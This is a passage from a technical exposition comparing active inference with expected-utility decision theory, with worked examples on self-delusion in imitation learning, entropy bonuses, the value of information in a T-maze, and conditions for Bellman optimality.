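An agent that learns by copying an expert faces the same problem if the expert knew something it doesn't. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones, learns from records of the expert's choices and results but never sees what the expert knew. In those records the prize follows whichever box the expert opens, so

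p(prize | a) = 1, but p(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

The first number is correct as a prediction about the expert. When the model chooses a box itself, its choice is a guess, but it then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and they apply the same objection to agents that condition on a goal or a high return.

Ortega and colleagues also tested repeated choices among five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. They ran each method three times, for 20 rounds per run. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a worse one in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it was mainly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

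Six runs are very few, but the probabilities explain the pattern. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. A loss divides those odds by three, so they double each time the model plays the machine and loses. If the model treats its choice as an intervention, only the loss changes the odds, cutting them to a third.

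The remedy is to leave out the probability of the model's own actions when updating its beliefs, but still learn from the results of those actions. The model can then sample a possible hidden cause from its current beliefs and do what the expert would do in that case, which is called Thompson sampling. This requires a model of the hidden cause. If there isn't one, Ortega and colleagues propose training with an expert who knows the cause. At each step the model chooses an action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. The lower the probability the model assigned to the expert's action, the more training penalises it, but the sequence continues from the model's own action.

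This training doesn't work with recordings alone. When the model departs from what the expert did, the recording can't show what would have happened next, and another recording may have a different hidden cause. More data doesn't solve the problem, and Ortega and colleagues left it open. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relates it to a well-known failure in learning to drive from demonstrations. When a driver brakes for a hazard, the brake light on the dashboard comes on. A program trained on the recordings may learn to brake whenever the light is already on. This mistake is much less likely if the program's observations show the hazard clearly enough, and the self-delusion disappears if there are no hidden causes.

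Everitt and colleagues' causal agent treats only its next action as an intervention and its past actions as evidence, whereas Ortega and colleagues treat past actions as interventions too. Either approach can be right, depending on what caused the past actions. A parasite may have influenced what an infected person did yesterday, so her behaviour is evidence about her health. By contrast, the sequence model chose its box without access to the expert's knowledge, so its choice is not evidence of where the prize is.

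## Matching a preferred distribution of outcomes

Active inference and expected-utility planning can disagree even when the state is fully observable. Suppose the only state that matters to the traveller is whether she arrives on time, and she can observe it directly. Her preferred distribution is still 0.95 for on time and 0.05 for late. A train that is never late has an expected free energy, G, of 0.05. A train that is late one day in twenty matches her preferred distribution exactly, so its G is zero and she prefers it. She would also choose a train that is late one day in ten, which has a G of 0.02, over the train that is never late.

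### A bonus for unpredictable outcomes

When the agent observes the state fully, there is no ambiguity and only risk is left:

G(a) = D(q(o | a) ‖ p*(o)) = −[Σ q(o | a) ln p*(o) + H(q(o | a))], summing over outcomes o.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the preferred distribution proportional to exp(β u(o)), where β sets how strongly the agent cares about utility. Then

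−G(a) = β EU(a) + H(q(o | a)) − constant.

The constant is the same for every action, so the agent ranks actions by expected utility plus the entropy of their outcomes. Between two actions with equal expected utility, it prefers the one whose outcomes are less predictable.

Suppose a diner can order soup, which has a utility of 1, or the chef's surprise, which is equally likely to be curry or salad. The surprise has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. If she likes curry and salad equally and β is 1, she'll order the surprise even if each dish has a utility up to 0.69 lower than the soup's. Each dish can therefore be as little as half as probable as the soup in her preferred distribution.

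Now suppose the curry has a utility of 1.2 and the salad 0.6:

| | Soup | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.59 |
| Sum with utilities multiplied by 7 | 7.00 | 6.99 |

An expected-utility maximiser orders the soup. The active inference agent orders the surprise 64% of the time at a precision of 1 and 99.7% of the time at a precision of 10. Raising the precision doesn't make the agent favour the soup, because it multiplies the entropy as well as the utilities. Multiplying only the utilities does, because the difference in expected utility grows while the entropy stays at 0.69. The soup has the better score once the factor is above 6.9. Da Costa and colleagues prove the general result that, in the limit as this factor, β, grows without bound, the agent maximises expected reward and uses entropy only to break ties.

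The bonus also depends on how the modeller lists the outcomes. Suppose the soup comes in a blue or a white bowl at random, and the diner doesn't care which. If the modeller counts these as two outcomes, each with a utility of 1, the soup's score rises to 1.69, which is higher than the surprise's. The modeller can prevent this by splitting the soup's preferred probability between the two bowls, but then the preferred distribution no longer follows from the utilities alone.

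### Breaking the independence axiom

With the original utilities, the diner would also choose the surprise over a guaranteed curry, since 1.59 is more than 1.2. The surprise is never better than curry, and half the time it is salad. Her choice doesn't maximise expected utility under any utility function that ranks curry above salad, so an unusual attitude to risk can't explain it. By contrast, the photographer who conditioned on an exponential success variable was maximising the expected value of exp(u).

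Her choice breaks the independence axiom, the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. She prefers a guaranteed curry to a guaranteed salad. If a coin toss replaces each option with curry half the time, the axiom requires her to still prefer the first. The first option is still a guaranteed curry, but the second is now the surprise, an even chance of curry or salad, and she prefers the surprise.

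Expected utility obeys the axiom because it is a weighted average. Replacing each gamble with curry half the time halves the difference between their expected utilities but can't reverse it. Entropy isn't this kind of average, because mixing two certain outcomes creates entropy that neither had.

Larger utilities reduce the violation but don't remove it. If the diner's utilities are seven times as large, she prefers a certain curry to the surprise, but she would still rather have a 1.5% chance of salad than none. A small enough chance of a different outcome always raises entropy by more than it lowers expected utility.

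She can also lose by acting on these preferences if she looks only one choice ahead. Suppose she is sure to get curry and can swap it for the surprise by giving up 0.2 in utility. She swaps, because 1.39 is more than 1.2. Half the time she gets salad, and she then gives up another 0.5 to change it for curry. She always ends up with the curry she started with, having lost an average of 0.45 in utility.

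### Kuhn's paraglider

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) compares the two theories using the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first is 1 km high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high, and she reaches the top with probability 0.4. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm, which counts as a height of zero. The expected height is 0.6 km for both mountains.

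Kuhn gives the expected-utility agent a utility of height raised to a power c. The agent is risk-averse if c is below 1 and risk-seeking if it is above 1. The active inference agent has a preferred distribution proportional to exp(height). For example:

| Agent | First mountain | Second mountain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (c = 0.5), expected utility | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Risk-neutral (c = 1), expected utility | 0.60 | 0.60 |
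| Risk-seeking (c = 2), expected utility | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Active inference, expected height plus entropy | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The active inference agent is indifferent between the two mountains, while the risk-averse agent climbs the first and the risk-seeking agent climbs the second. Kuhn argues that expected utility may therefore be better at producing the cautious behaviour that supporters of active inference want.

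The entropy bonus does not affect this result, because both climbs have a 60/40 split between two outcomes and so have equal entropy. The active inference agent is indifferent because Kuhn used height itself as the log preference, which makes the agent risk-neutral in height. If the log preference were the square root of height, the agent would prefer the first mountain. Kuhn recognises that individual utility functions would remove this difference, but thinks they are hard to reconcile with the physicalist philosophy behind active inference.

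The entropy bonus can change the paraglider's choice if she also has a safe path up the first mountain. The safe path is certain to take her to 1 km and scores 1. The dangerous path to the same summit has a 40% chance of ending in the chasm but scores 1.27, so she takes it. If she measures height in hundreds of metres instead, the safe path scores 10 and the dangerous one 6.67, so she takes the safe path. Unlike in Bayesian decision theory, changing the unit can change her choice, because it changes the size of the utilities relative to the entropy.

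### Evidence and divergence objectives

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, describe two ways to turn a preferred distribution into an objective. An *evidence objective* maximises the expected log preference alone, which favours outcomes near the peak of the preferred distribution. A *divergence objective* minimises D(q ‖ p*), which includes the entropy bonus and so favours a spread of outcomes with the same shape as the preferred distribution.

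Millidge and colleagues illustrated the difference between the evidence and divergence objectives with a preferred distribution made from two bell curves, with means of 1 and 4 and variances of 1 and 0.4. They adjusted a predicted distribution, also made from two bell curves, to optimise each objective. Under the evidence objective, it collapsed into a very narrow spike at the highest point of the preferred distribution. Under the divergence objective, it reproduced the preferred distribution almost exactly. If the preferred distribution has a single very sharp peak, both objectives give the same result.

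Millidge and colleagues count control as inference among the evidence methods. It often includes an entropy bonus too, as in Levine's repair, but that bonus is for the agent's choice of action. If the diner gets a bonus for choosing unpredictably, she orders the surprise 48% of the time. If she gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes and samples at a precision of 1, she orders it 64% of the time. Only the second bonus changes which order scores better.

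When states are hidden, G also includes ambiguity. With finitely many outcomes and correct beliefs, ambiguity can't be negative, so G is never lower than the divergence. Millidge and colleagues say this holds only if the information gain exceeds the entropy of the outcomes, but their equation implies that the information gain must not exceed the entropy, which is always true here. Ambiguity shrinks the entropy bonus until it equals the information gain. The diner still gets the whole bonus because the dish is itself the state, so seeing it counts as information.

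One argument for a divergence objective is that it explains probability matching, in which people choose options in proportion to how often each one pays. Suppose one option pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone who matches these probabilities chooses the first option 90% of the time and gets paid on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of tries. If she can choose any mixture of the two options, minimising the divergence between her actual and preferred rates of payment leads to this mixture only if her preferred rate is 82%. If she prefers to be paid 90% of the time or more, it leads her to choose the first option every time.

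### Should an agent want a spread of outcomes?

Some defend the entropy bonus on the grounds that a living system should keep its options open, an interpretation that Da Costa and colleagues mention and Kuhn also uses. But entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is, regardless of who or what decides it. If a chef tosses a coin to choose a diner's meal, the entropy goes up, but the diner has no more options than before.

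Empowerment fits the phrase better. It measures how much information an agent's actions carry about later states. If the diner can pick curry or salad herself, her empowerment is up to 0.69 nats, and if the chef picks at random, it is zero. When Millidge and colleagues expand the divergence over past and future observations, one of the terms is a generalised form of empowerment. But the total is still a divergence, so it rewards the coin toss.

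Another defence is that an organism survives across a range of conditions, so a distribution may describe its needs better than a single target. But an organism can tolerate a range without wanting to spread across it. Suppose an animal's preferred distribution gives its blood sugar a 25% chance of being at the low end of the healthy range, 50% of being in the middle and 25% of being at the high end. Keeping its blood sugar always in the middle gives a G of 0.69, while letting it drift through the whole range in those proportions gives a G of zero. Minimising G therefore favours drifting, though the animal would need some reason beyond tolerating the range to prefer it.

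Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that people sometimes want a mixture of outcomes for its own sake. In their example, Bob has scrambled eggs for breakfast about 60% of the time and porridge the rest. He would probably be less happy if he had to eat eggs, his favourite, every morning. They conclude that preferences are naturally probabilistic and that always choosing the favourite only approximates what an agent wants.

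An expected-utility agent, however, can plan for variety in Bob's breakfasts without preferring randomness. If he enjoys porridge more after a day of eggs, his utility depends on the sequence of breakfasts. Drawing each breakfast at random is a poor way to get variety, because he would have the same breakfast as the day before 52% of the time.

Millidge and colleagues defend divergence objectives on more practical grounds. They accept that an agent with such an objective earns slightly less reward when there is nothing to explore, but expect it to do better in changing environments because it keeps learning. This advantage depends on whether the unpredictable outcomes teach the agent something useful. Finding out which dish the chef made doesn't help the diner with any later choice, yet the diner's objective still includes the full bonus of 0.69.

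### Conditioning on a distribution

An agent could also treat its preferred distribution as evidence and infer its action from that. Gottwald and Braun discuss one way to do this, which uses a rule from Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher behind evidential decision theory. The probability of an action is

p(a) = Σ p*(o) p(a | o), summing over outcomes o.

The agent draws a goal from its preferred distribution, then infers which action would have led to it. Gottwald and Braun warn that this ignores whether the agent can reach the goal.

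The paraglider illustrates how serious this is. Her preferred distribution gives the second summit a probability of 55%, the first 33% and the chasm 12%. Suppose both paths have equal priors, and bad weather cuts her chance of reaching the second summit from 40% to 1%. Her probability of trying to climb it changes as follows, with a precision of 1 wherever she samples from a softmax:

| Method | 40% chance of the summit | 1% chance of the summit |
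|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | 62% | 63% |
| Condition on success, exponential in height | 54% | 34% |
| Softmax over expected height | 50% | 36% |
| Expected free energy | 50% | 23% |

Under Jeffrey's rule, she becomes slightly more likely to take the second path when that climb becomes nearly hopeless. She still takes it whenever she draws the second summit as her goal, because no other path leads there. Her preferred distribution also gives the chasm some probability, and the second path is now more likely to end there, which causes the small increase. Conditioning on success avoids this because it takes into account each path's chance of success.

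Stochastic conditioning, which Tolpin and Dobkin use, treats a whole distribution as observed. For an outcome distribution d, the probability of an action is

p(a | o ~ d) ∝ p(a) exp(Σ d(o) ln p(o | a)), summing over outcomes o.

If d is the preferred distribution, this favours actions with a low D(p* ‖ q). Expected free energy uses the same divergence with the arguments reversed. The order matters a lot here because, under D(p* ‖ q), an action gets zero weight if there is even one preferred outcome it can never produce. Neither of the paraglider's paths can reach both summits, so both get zero weight and the method gives no answer.

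Tolpin and Dobkin avoid this by putting the preferences in the model and conditioning on the agent's forecast. In their example, Alice wants to meet Bob at one of two bars but doesn't know which he will choose. She would ordinarily go to the first bar 55% of the time, and she expects the same of Bob. Her wish to meet him is also a probability. If she had no favourite bar and knew where he was going, she would go there 90% of the time. She then conditions on her forecast of Bob's choice, which gives each bar a weight of

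prior × exp(expected log preference).

This is a softmax over an evidence objective, with no bonus for unpredictable outcomes. Alice goes to the first bar 60% of the time. Ordinary conditioning on meeting Bob also gives 60%, but Tolpin and Dobkin object that someone who simply wants to meet him should always go to the bar he is more likely to choose. In their model, the probability that Alice goes to that bar approaches 1 as her desired probability of meeting Bob approaches 1. Raising the desired probability from 90% to 99% increases her probability of going there only from 60% to 66%.

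If Bob has the same preferences and they both keep reasoning about each other's choice, each ends up going to the first bar 85% of the time. They then meet on about 75% of evenings, although they would meet every time if both always went there.

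## A maze with a clue: the value of information

Learning which dish the chef had made didn't help the diner, but information can help an agent get what it wants. Papers on active inference usually illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. A mouse starts in the centre. One of the two upper arms has cheese, the other has something unpleasant, and the mouse doesn't know which is which. The lower arm has only a clue that shows where the cheese is. Nuijten and colleagues call this maze a canonical benchmark for information-seeking and trace it to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues.

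### Three agents in the maze

*Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* (Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) simulates three agents in this maze. The mouse has two moves and can't leave an upper arm after entering it. The arm with the cheese gives the good outcome 98% of the time. The good outcome has a log preference of 6, the bad one −6, and every other outcome 0.

All three agents used the same model of the maze. One minimised expected free energy, one maximised information gain alone, and one maximised expected log preference, which Sajid and colleagues identify with Bayesian decision theory. Each ran 50 trials and began every trial assigning the two arms equal probability of holding the cheese.

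The active inference agent read the clue and then went to the cheese in every trial. The information-gain agent read the clue and then stayed there or returned to the centre. The utility agent was equally likely to start by reading the clue or staying in the centre. If it read the clue, it went to the correct arm next. If it stayed in the centre, its second move could be left, right or down. Sajid and colleagues say this is because the utility agent places no value on the information, so it is indifferent between the clue and the centre.

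None of the agents could learn from one trial to the next, which mattered because the cheese was in the left arm in 46 of the 50 trials. Sajid and colleagues scored performance on a separate scale, with 5 points for reaching the cheese by way of the clue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for going straight to the wrong arm. Always going left would have scored 420, and always reading the clue first 250. *Making the Environment an Informative Place* describes a similar simulation in which the agent could learn and stopped reading the clue after enough trials.

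### Kuhn's reply

Kuhn argues that an expected-utility agent would read the clue. He gives the cheese a utility of 1 and the wrong arm −1. A mouse that goes straight to an arm can expect

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0,

while a mouse that reads the clue and then goes to the cheese gets 1. With the settings that Sajid and colleagues used, the comparison is between 0 and 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76.

Kuhn also considers a version from a later paper, *Active inference as a model of agency*, in which the mouse can leave an arm and gets a reward after each move. If it goes straight to the correct arm, it stays there and collects 2. If it picks the wrong arm, it loses 1, switches and gains 1, for a total of 0. Reading the clue first always gives a total of 1. Choosing an arm without reading the clue also gives 1 on average, because a wrong choice shows the mouse which arm is correct.

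The choice now depends on the mouse's attitude to risk. Kuhn defines utility as the total reward raised to a power c, so the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2ᶜ and reading the clue is worth 1. If c is 1, the two options are equally good. If c is 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.71 and the mouse reads the clue. If c is 2, the gamble is worth 2 and the mouse takes it. A risk-neutral mouse has no reason to read this clue, so its indifference isn't a failure to value information.

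### What the simulation compared

Kuhn's mouse plans to go wherever the clue points, but the agents in the simulation couldn't make such a plan. They chose among ten fixed pairs of moves, such as reading the clue and then going left. Before the mouse has read the clue, going left afterwards looks as likely to be wrong as right, so this plan has an expected utility of 0. So do the other nine. The standard formula for expected free energy also gives each plan an information gain, in nats:

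| Plan | Number of plans | Expected utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre, then an upper arm | 2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Centre, then the clue | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Clue, then the centre | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| An upper arm, and stay | 2 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Clue, then an upper arm | 2 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Clue, and stay | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |

All ten plans have the same expected utility, so the utility agent's behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. Four plans begin by staying in the centre, four begin by going to the clue, and one begins with each upper arm. If the program adds up the probabilities of all plans with the same first move and takes the move with the highest total, the mouse will be equally likely to stay or read the clue, and it will never go straight to an upper arm. Sajid and colleagues report this pattern.

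The active inference agent also scores fixed plans, so its scores don't reflect how the clue will help it find the cheese. It reads the clue only for the information gain. Its best-scoring plan at the start is to read the clue and stay there, because that plan's score includes the same 0.69 nats twice. This happens because the forecast for the second move doesn't account for what the mouse will already have read. The mouse gets the cheese because it plans again after its first move, when it knows where the cheese is.

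The simulation compared the same planner, limited to fixed plans, with and without a bonus for learning. In this maze, the bonus can make up for that limitation. But Bayesian decision theory doesn't restrict agents to fixed plans, so the simulation doesn't show how an agent following the theory would behave. An expected-utility agent that can plan to react to the clue always reads it.

### What information is worth

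In Bayesian decision theory, the value of an observation is the rise in expected utility from seeing it before choosing:

value of information = Σ p(o) max EU(a | o) − max EU(a),

where each maximum is over actions a and the sum is over possible observations o. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the idea from Ronald Howard, who in 1966 defined the value of information as what a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's version covers observations that reveal only part of the truth.

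With Kuhn's utilities, the clue is worth 1 − 0 = 1 to a mouse that can't leave the arms. If the clue were correct only 75% of the time, the mouse would still follow it, but its expected utility would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the clue would be worth 0.5.

The value of information can't be negative, because an agent can always ignore what it sees and do what it would have done anyway. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a well-known proof that free evidence never lowers expected utility on average for an agent that updates by Bayes' theorem and maximises expected utility. The evidence raises expected utility if at least one possible result would change the agent's choice.

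The theorem assumes that looking doesn't affect what the agent is uncertain about. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, where the evidential agents declined a free look inside the opaque box. The theorem is also about averages, so a free observation can mislead an agent on a particular occasion.

Information can be relevant to a choice and still be worth nothing. Before the traveller looks at the display board, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a signal fault, which gives the tram a 0.95 chance of being on time. A warning on the board would lower the tram's chance to 0.9, and no warning would raise it. The tram is better than the bus in both cases, so the board has no value to her, even though she can expect to gain 0.05 nats of information about the fault by looking. Knowing for certain whether there was a fault would be worth 0.01, because she would take the bus when there was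 one, and her chance of arriving on time would rise from 0.95 to 0.96.

### Planning over beliefs

When an agent can't see the state of the world directly, it can plan over its beliefs instead. Engineers call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The value V of a belief b is

V(b) = max [r(b, a) + δ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′)],

where the maximum is over actions, r is the expected immediate reward and δ is a discount on later rewards. The new belief b′ is what Bayes' theorem gives after action a and observation o. This equation includes the value of information because the agent works out the best action separately for each belief it might come to have.

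For the mouse, let b be the probability that the cheese is on the left. With one move remaining and Kuhn's utilities, going left is worth 2b − 1 and going right is worth 1 − 2b, so

V(b) = |2b − 1|.

V is 0 when the mouse has no idea where the cheese is and 1 when it is certain. Reading the clue moves b from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. V is 1 in both cases, so the average value after reading the clue is 1.

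A planner restricted to fixed sequences averages the beliefs before it calculates the value. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, where V is 0, so this planner assigns the clue no value. V is lowest at 0.5 and rises on either side, so the average of V at the two beliefs is higher than V at the average belief. Wei proves in general that planning to react is never worse than planning a fixed sequence.

### A coin that affects nothing

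Suppose the maze also has a coin under a cup, and nothing the mouse cares about depends on how it landed. Seeing the coin can't change what the mouse should do next, so the value of this information is 0. But if the coin is fair and the mouse's model includes it as a hidden state, looking under the cup gives an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An active inference mouse would look even if this lowered its expected log preference by up to 0.69. If the mouse knew the coin had a 90% chance of landing heads, the limit would be 0.33.

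The result depends on how the modeller describes the problem, as it did with the causes of the traveller's delays. If the model treats what the mouse sees under the cup as pure chance, with no hidden state behind it, the information gain is zero.

Information gain also does not depend on the stakes. If the cheese and the unpleasant outcome both become ten times as important, the clue's value rises tenfold, but its information gain is still 0.69 nats.

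*Regimes of Expectations* defends the bonus by arguing that resolving uncertainty is valuable in itself, and that utility-based accounts of behaviour miss this. People do often enjoy finding things out, but so can an expected-utility agent, if its utility depends on what it knows as well as on what it gets. A curious person might give a high utility to learning how a novel ends and none to learning how a stranger's coin landed. In expected free energy, by contrast, a nat of information about any hidden state is worth one unit of log preference.

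### Wei's comparison with the optimal plan

Wei asks how far an agent that minimises expected free energy falls short of the best possible expected reward. He compares three planners, which all update their beliefs as they act. The optimal planner plans over beliefs and accounts for how it will respond to future observations. The naive planner has the same rewards but plans as if it would never observe anything again. The active inference planner forecasts like the naive one but adds information gain to the reward. The utility agent in the simulation was a naive planner in this sense.

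Wei's main theorem limits how much reward the naive and active inference planners can lose relative to the optimal one:

naive planner: E + (C + 1) δ R I / (1 − δ)²

active inference planner: the same, minus (C + 1) I / (1 − δ).

I is the average information gain under the optimal policy, R is the size of the largest reward, and C is a limit on how far the planners' behaviour can stray from the optimal policy. E covers other planning errors. The theorem supports the idea that a bonus for learning can partly replace planning how to react, and Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates the optimal policy.

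However, the improvement is small. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 2, the bonus removes about 6% of the term that contains information gain. The limits are also on the worst case, so a lower limit for active inference doesn't prove that it earns more reward.

The theorem's assumptions are also strong. One is that every action the planners take is expected to yield at least 2 nats of information, which requires at least eight possible observations. The mouse's clue yields 0.69 nats, and only once, so the theorem doesn't apply to the T-maze. It can't apply to any long problem with a fixed hidden state either, because the agent eventually runs out of things to learn. Wei notes that in many problems the uncertainty disappears after a few steps, after which the three planners behave almost alike.

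Wei also assumes that preferences are strong enough that the reward an agent gains from an observation outweighs the information it can no longer gain afterwards. A further assumption is that one measure of planning error is no larger for the active inference planner than for the naive one. Wei considers this second assumption reasonable because the bonus encourages the agent to seek information as the optimal agent does, but that is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish.

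### When a reward for learning helps

The information-gain bonus is most useful when planning over beliefs would take too much computation. If each of four actions can have ten different results, a planner that considers every action and result over four steps has to examine 40⁴, or 2.56 million, sequences, compared with 256 fixed plans. The bonus gives a simpler planner some reason to gather information before it acts.

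Other methods that save computation can fail in the opposite way to the naive planner. QMDP, which Wei discusses, assumes the agent will see the full state at the next step. An agent that expects to learn where the cheese is without doing anything has no reason to go and read a clue. Engineers therefore often add separate rules that make such planners gather information, and Wei compares expected free energy to these rules. Researchers also use bonuses for gathering information when an agent has to learn from repeated choices which option gives the most reward.

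A short planning horizon can also make the bonus useful. In the maze in *Active Inference* (2026), the agent plans only one move ahead, so it can't see that the clue will lead to cheese. *Active Inference* attributes its choice to read the clue anyway to the one bit (0.69 nats) of information the clue provides. This explanation is incomplete, because an arm that always gives either cheese or a shock reveals the same bit. The clue scores better only if the risk of a shock lowers an arm's expected log preference below that of the clue. In the maze that Sajid and colleagues used, the arms are 98% reliable and reveal 0.60 nats, so the clue has a small lead even without a difference in expected log preference.

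An information bonus can affect the choice only if some actions yield more information than others. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) compares two agents in a maze with continuous positions. In the first agent's model, every move gives the same information gain, so the agent goes to the arm it already favours and stays there. In the second agent's model, observation noise depends on position, so some moves are more informative. This agent reads the clue, learns that its first guess was wrong and crosses to the other arm.

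An agent that seeks out a clue may still plan badly around it. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) tested an agent that kept the bonus for learning but whose planned actions couldn't depend on what the clue would reveal. The agent visited the clue in every episode but performed about as well as a standard active inference planner, which also doesn't fully exploit the clue. The bonus therefore leads an agent to seek information but doesn't give it the separate ability to plan how to use it.

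### When it misleads

The bonus can steer an agent away from useful information. Suppose the clue in the simulated maze is correct only 75% of the time, and the mouse can also look at the irrelevant coin. The coin has an information gain of 0.69 nats and the clue 0.13. An active inference mouse that scores fixed plans looks at the coin, then picks an arm at random and gets the good outcome half the time. An expected-utility mouse that plans to react to what it observes reads the clue and gets the good outcome 74% of the time. On the original scale from −6 to 6, this clue is worth 2.88 and the coin 0.

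This is most likely to happen when the available actions do little to achieve the agent's preferences. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* notes that information gain then dominates the choice. Wei's solution is to multiply all the utilities by a large number, so that information gain counts for less beside them, as the diner's entropy bonus did. This works if the agent plans to react to what it learns. Wei points out that such an agent already accounts for the value of information, so any further reward for information could distract it.

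Stronger preferences can make an agent that scores fixed plans perform worse. With the weak clue and the coin, however, multiplying the preferences changes nothing, because every fixed plan still has an expected utility of 0.

If reading the reliable clue reduces utility by 0.6, a tenth of the value of the cheese, the information gain of 0.69 outweighs the loss. A mouse that adds up the probabilities of plans with the same first move therefore reads the clue. If all the utilities double, the loss becomes 1.2 but the information gain stays at 0.69. The mouse now stays in the centre and then goes to an arm at random, even though reading the clue would raise its expected utility from 0 to 10.3. An expected-utility planner that can react to the clue reads it in both cases.

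## Plans of several steps

The simulated mouse read the clue only for its information, because a fixed plan can't make use of what the clue will reveal. The same fault appears in a problem with only two steps. An agent can choose A, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and ends the problem, or B, which uncovers a fair coin that has already landed. After choosing B, the agent guesses heads or tails, and it succeeds if the guess matches the coin and fails otherwise.

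The best policy is to choose B, look at the coin and name the side that is showing. An expected-utility planner finds this policy by letting the guess depend on the coin, so it values B at

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.

A planner that compares fixed sequences can only consider "B, then heads" and "B, then tails". Each succeeds half the time, so it values B at 0.5 and chooses A.

Conditioning on success can lead to the same mistake. If the agent models its later guess as random, it assigns B a 0.5 probability of success. With equal priors on A and B, the probability of A given success is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

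Both planners are right about the coin and about A, but wrong about what they will do later. If either had to start with B, it would see the coin, plan again and guess correctly, so B would succeed every time, although the planner valued it at 0.5.

### Predicting one's own later choices

One remedy is to settle the last decision first, as Shachter and Peot did. Toussaint and Storkey's repeated conditioning also works. In the first round, only matching guesses lead to success, so the revised policy always matches the coin. From the second round on, B is certain to succeed, and the probability of choosing it rises from 45% to 58%, then 70%, and on towards 100%.

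The agent shouldn't assume that its later choices will be perfect, though, because it will overrate B if they aren't. Suppose it will sample its guess from a softmax over the chances of success. At a precision of 1, it will match the coin 73% of the time, so B is worth 0.73. At a precision below about 0.4, B is worth less than 0.6 and A is the better choice. Similarly, an agent that will forget the coin more than 80% of the time before it guesses should choose A.

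A bonus for information can hide a bad prediction of this kind. Let w be the difference in log preference between success and failure. An active inference agent that scores fixed plans gives A a score of 0.6w, and gives each plan that begins with B

0.5w + 1.39.

The 1.39 is the coin's 0.69 nats counted twice, once when the agent sees the coin and once when it sees whether the guess was right, as happened with the clue in the maze. If w is 5, B has the better score, and the agent plans again after seeing the coin and succeeds every time, just as it would if it had valued B correctly. But if w is above 13.9, so that success matters more to the agent, it makes the mistake again and chooses A.

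### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues also ask when active inference finds the best policy over several steps. Their standard is *Bellman optimality*, which a policy meets if no other policy has a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a policy by working out the best last action for every state, then using those answers to work out the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

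The standard active inference scheme that Da Costa and colleagues examine groups fixed sequences of actions by their first action, rather than working backwards from the last step. It takes the action whose group has the highest total of exp(−G), where G is a sequence's expected free energy. They prove that the scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but that this guarantee doesn't extend to longer plans.

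This happens for two reasons. First, the total counts bad later actions as well as good ones. Suppose going left allows one plan with a −G of 2 and nine with a −G of 0, while going right allows ten plans with a −G of 1. The best plan begins on the left, but the total of exp(−G) is 16.4 for left and 27.2 for right. Stronger preferences can solve this, because the best plan then makes up most of the total. If every score were ten times as large, the agent would go left.

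The other reason is that the plans are fixed, and stronger preferences don't help with that. In the coin problem, stronger preferences make the agent more certain to choose A. But if every action has only one possible result, the agent has nothing to react to, so the standard scheme with sufficiently strong preferences is optimal over any number of steps.

A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps, according to a second theorem. Both theorems assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and which states bring reward. If some states are hidden, its beliefs about them must also come from exact Bayesian inference. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate beliefs, so its performance depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

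The theorems also assume infinitely sharp preferences, meaning that β, the number that multiplies the rewards, grows without limit. With a finite β, even the recursive agent can choose the worse option. Suppose that A now always succeeds and that a matching guess after B succeeds only 95% of the time. If success has a reward of 1, A scores β, while B scores 0.95β plus two entropy bonuses, 0.69 for the coin and 0.20 for the uncertain result of the guess. The agent therefore chooses B unless β is above 17.8. At that value, the agent's preferred distribution makes success more than 50 million times as probable as failure. If a matching guess succeeded 99% of the time, β would have to exceed 75.

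The closer two actions are in reward, the sharper the preferences have to be. In a problem with T steps and N states, where every suboptimal action loses at least δ in expected reward, it is enough for β to exceed

T ln N / δ.

With 10 steps, 100 states and a smallest loss of 0.01, this is about 4,600. So a finite β is enough for any particular problem, but no single value is enough for all of them.

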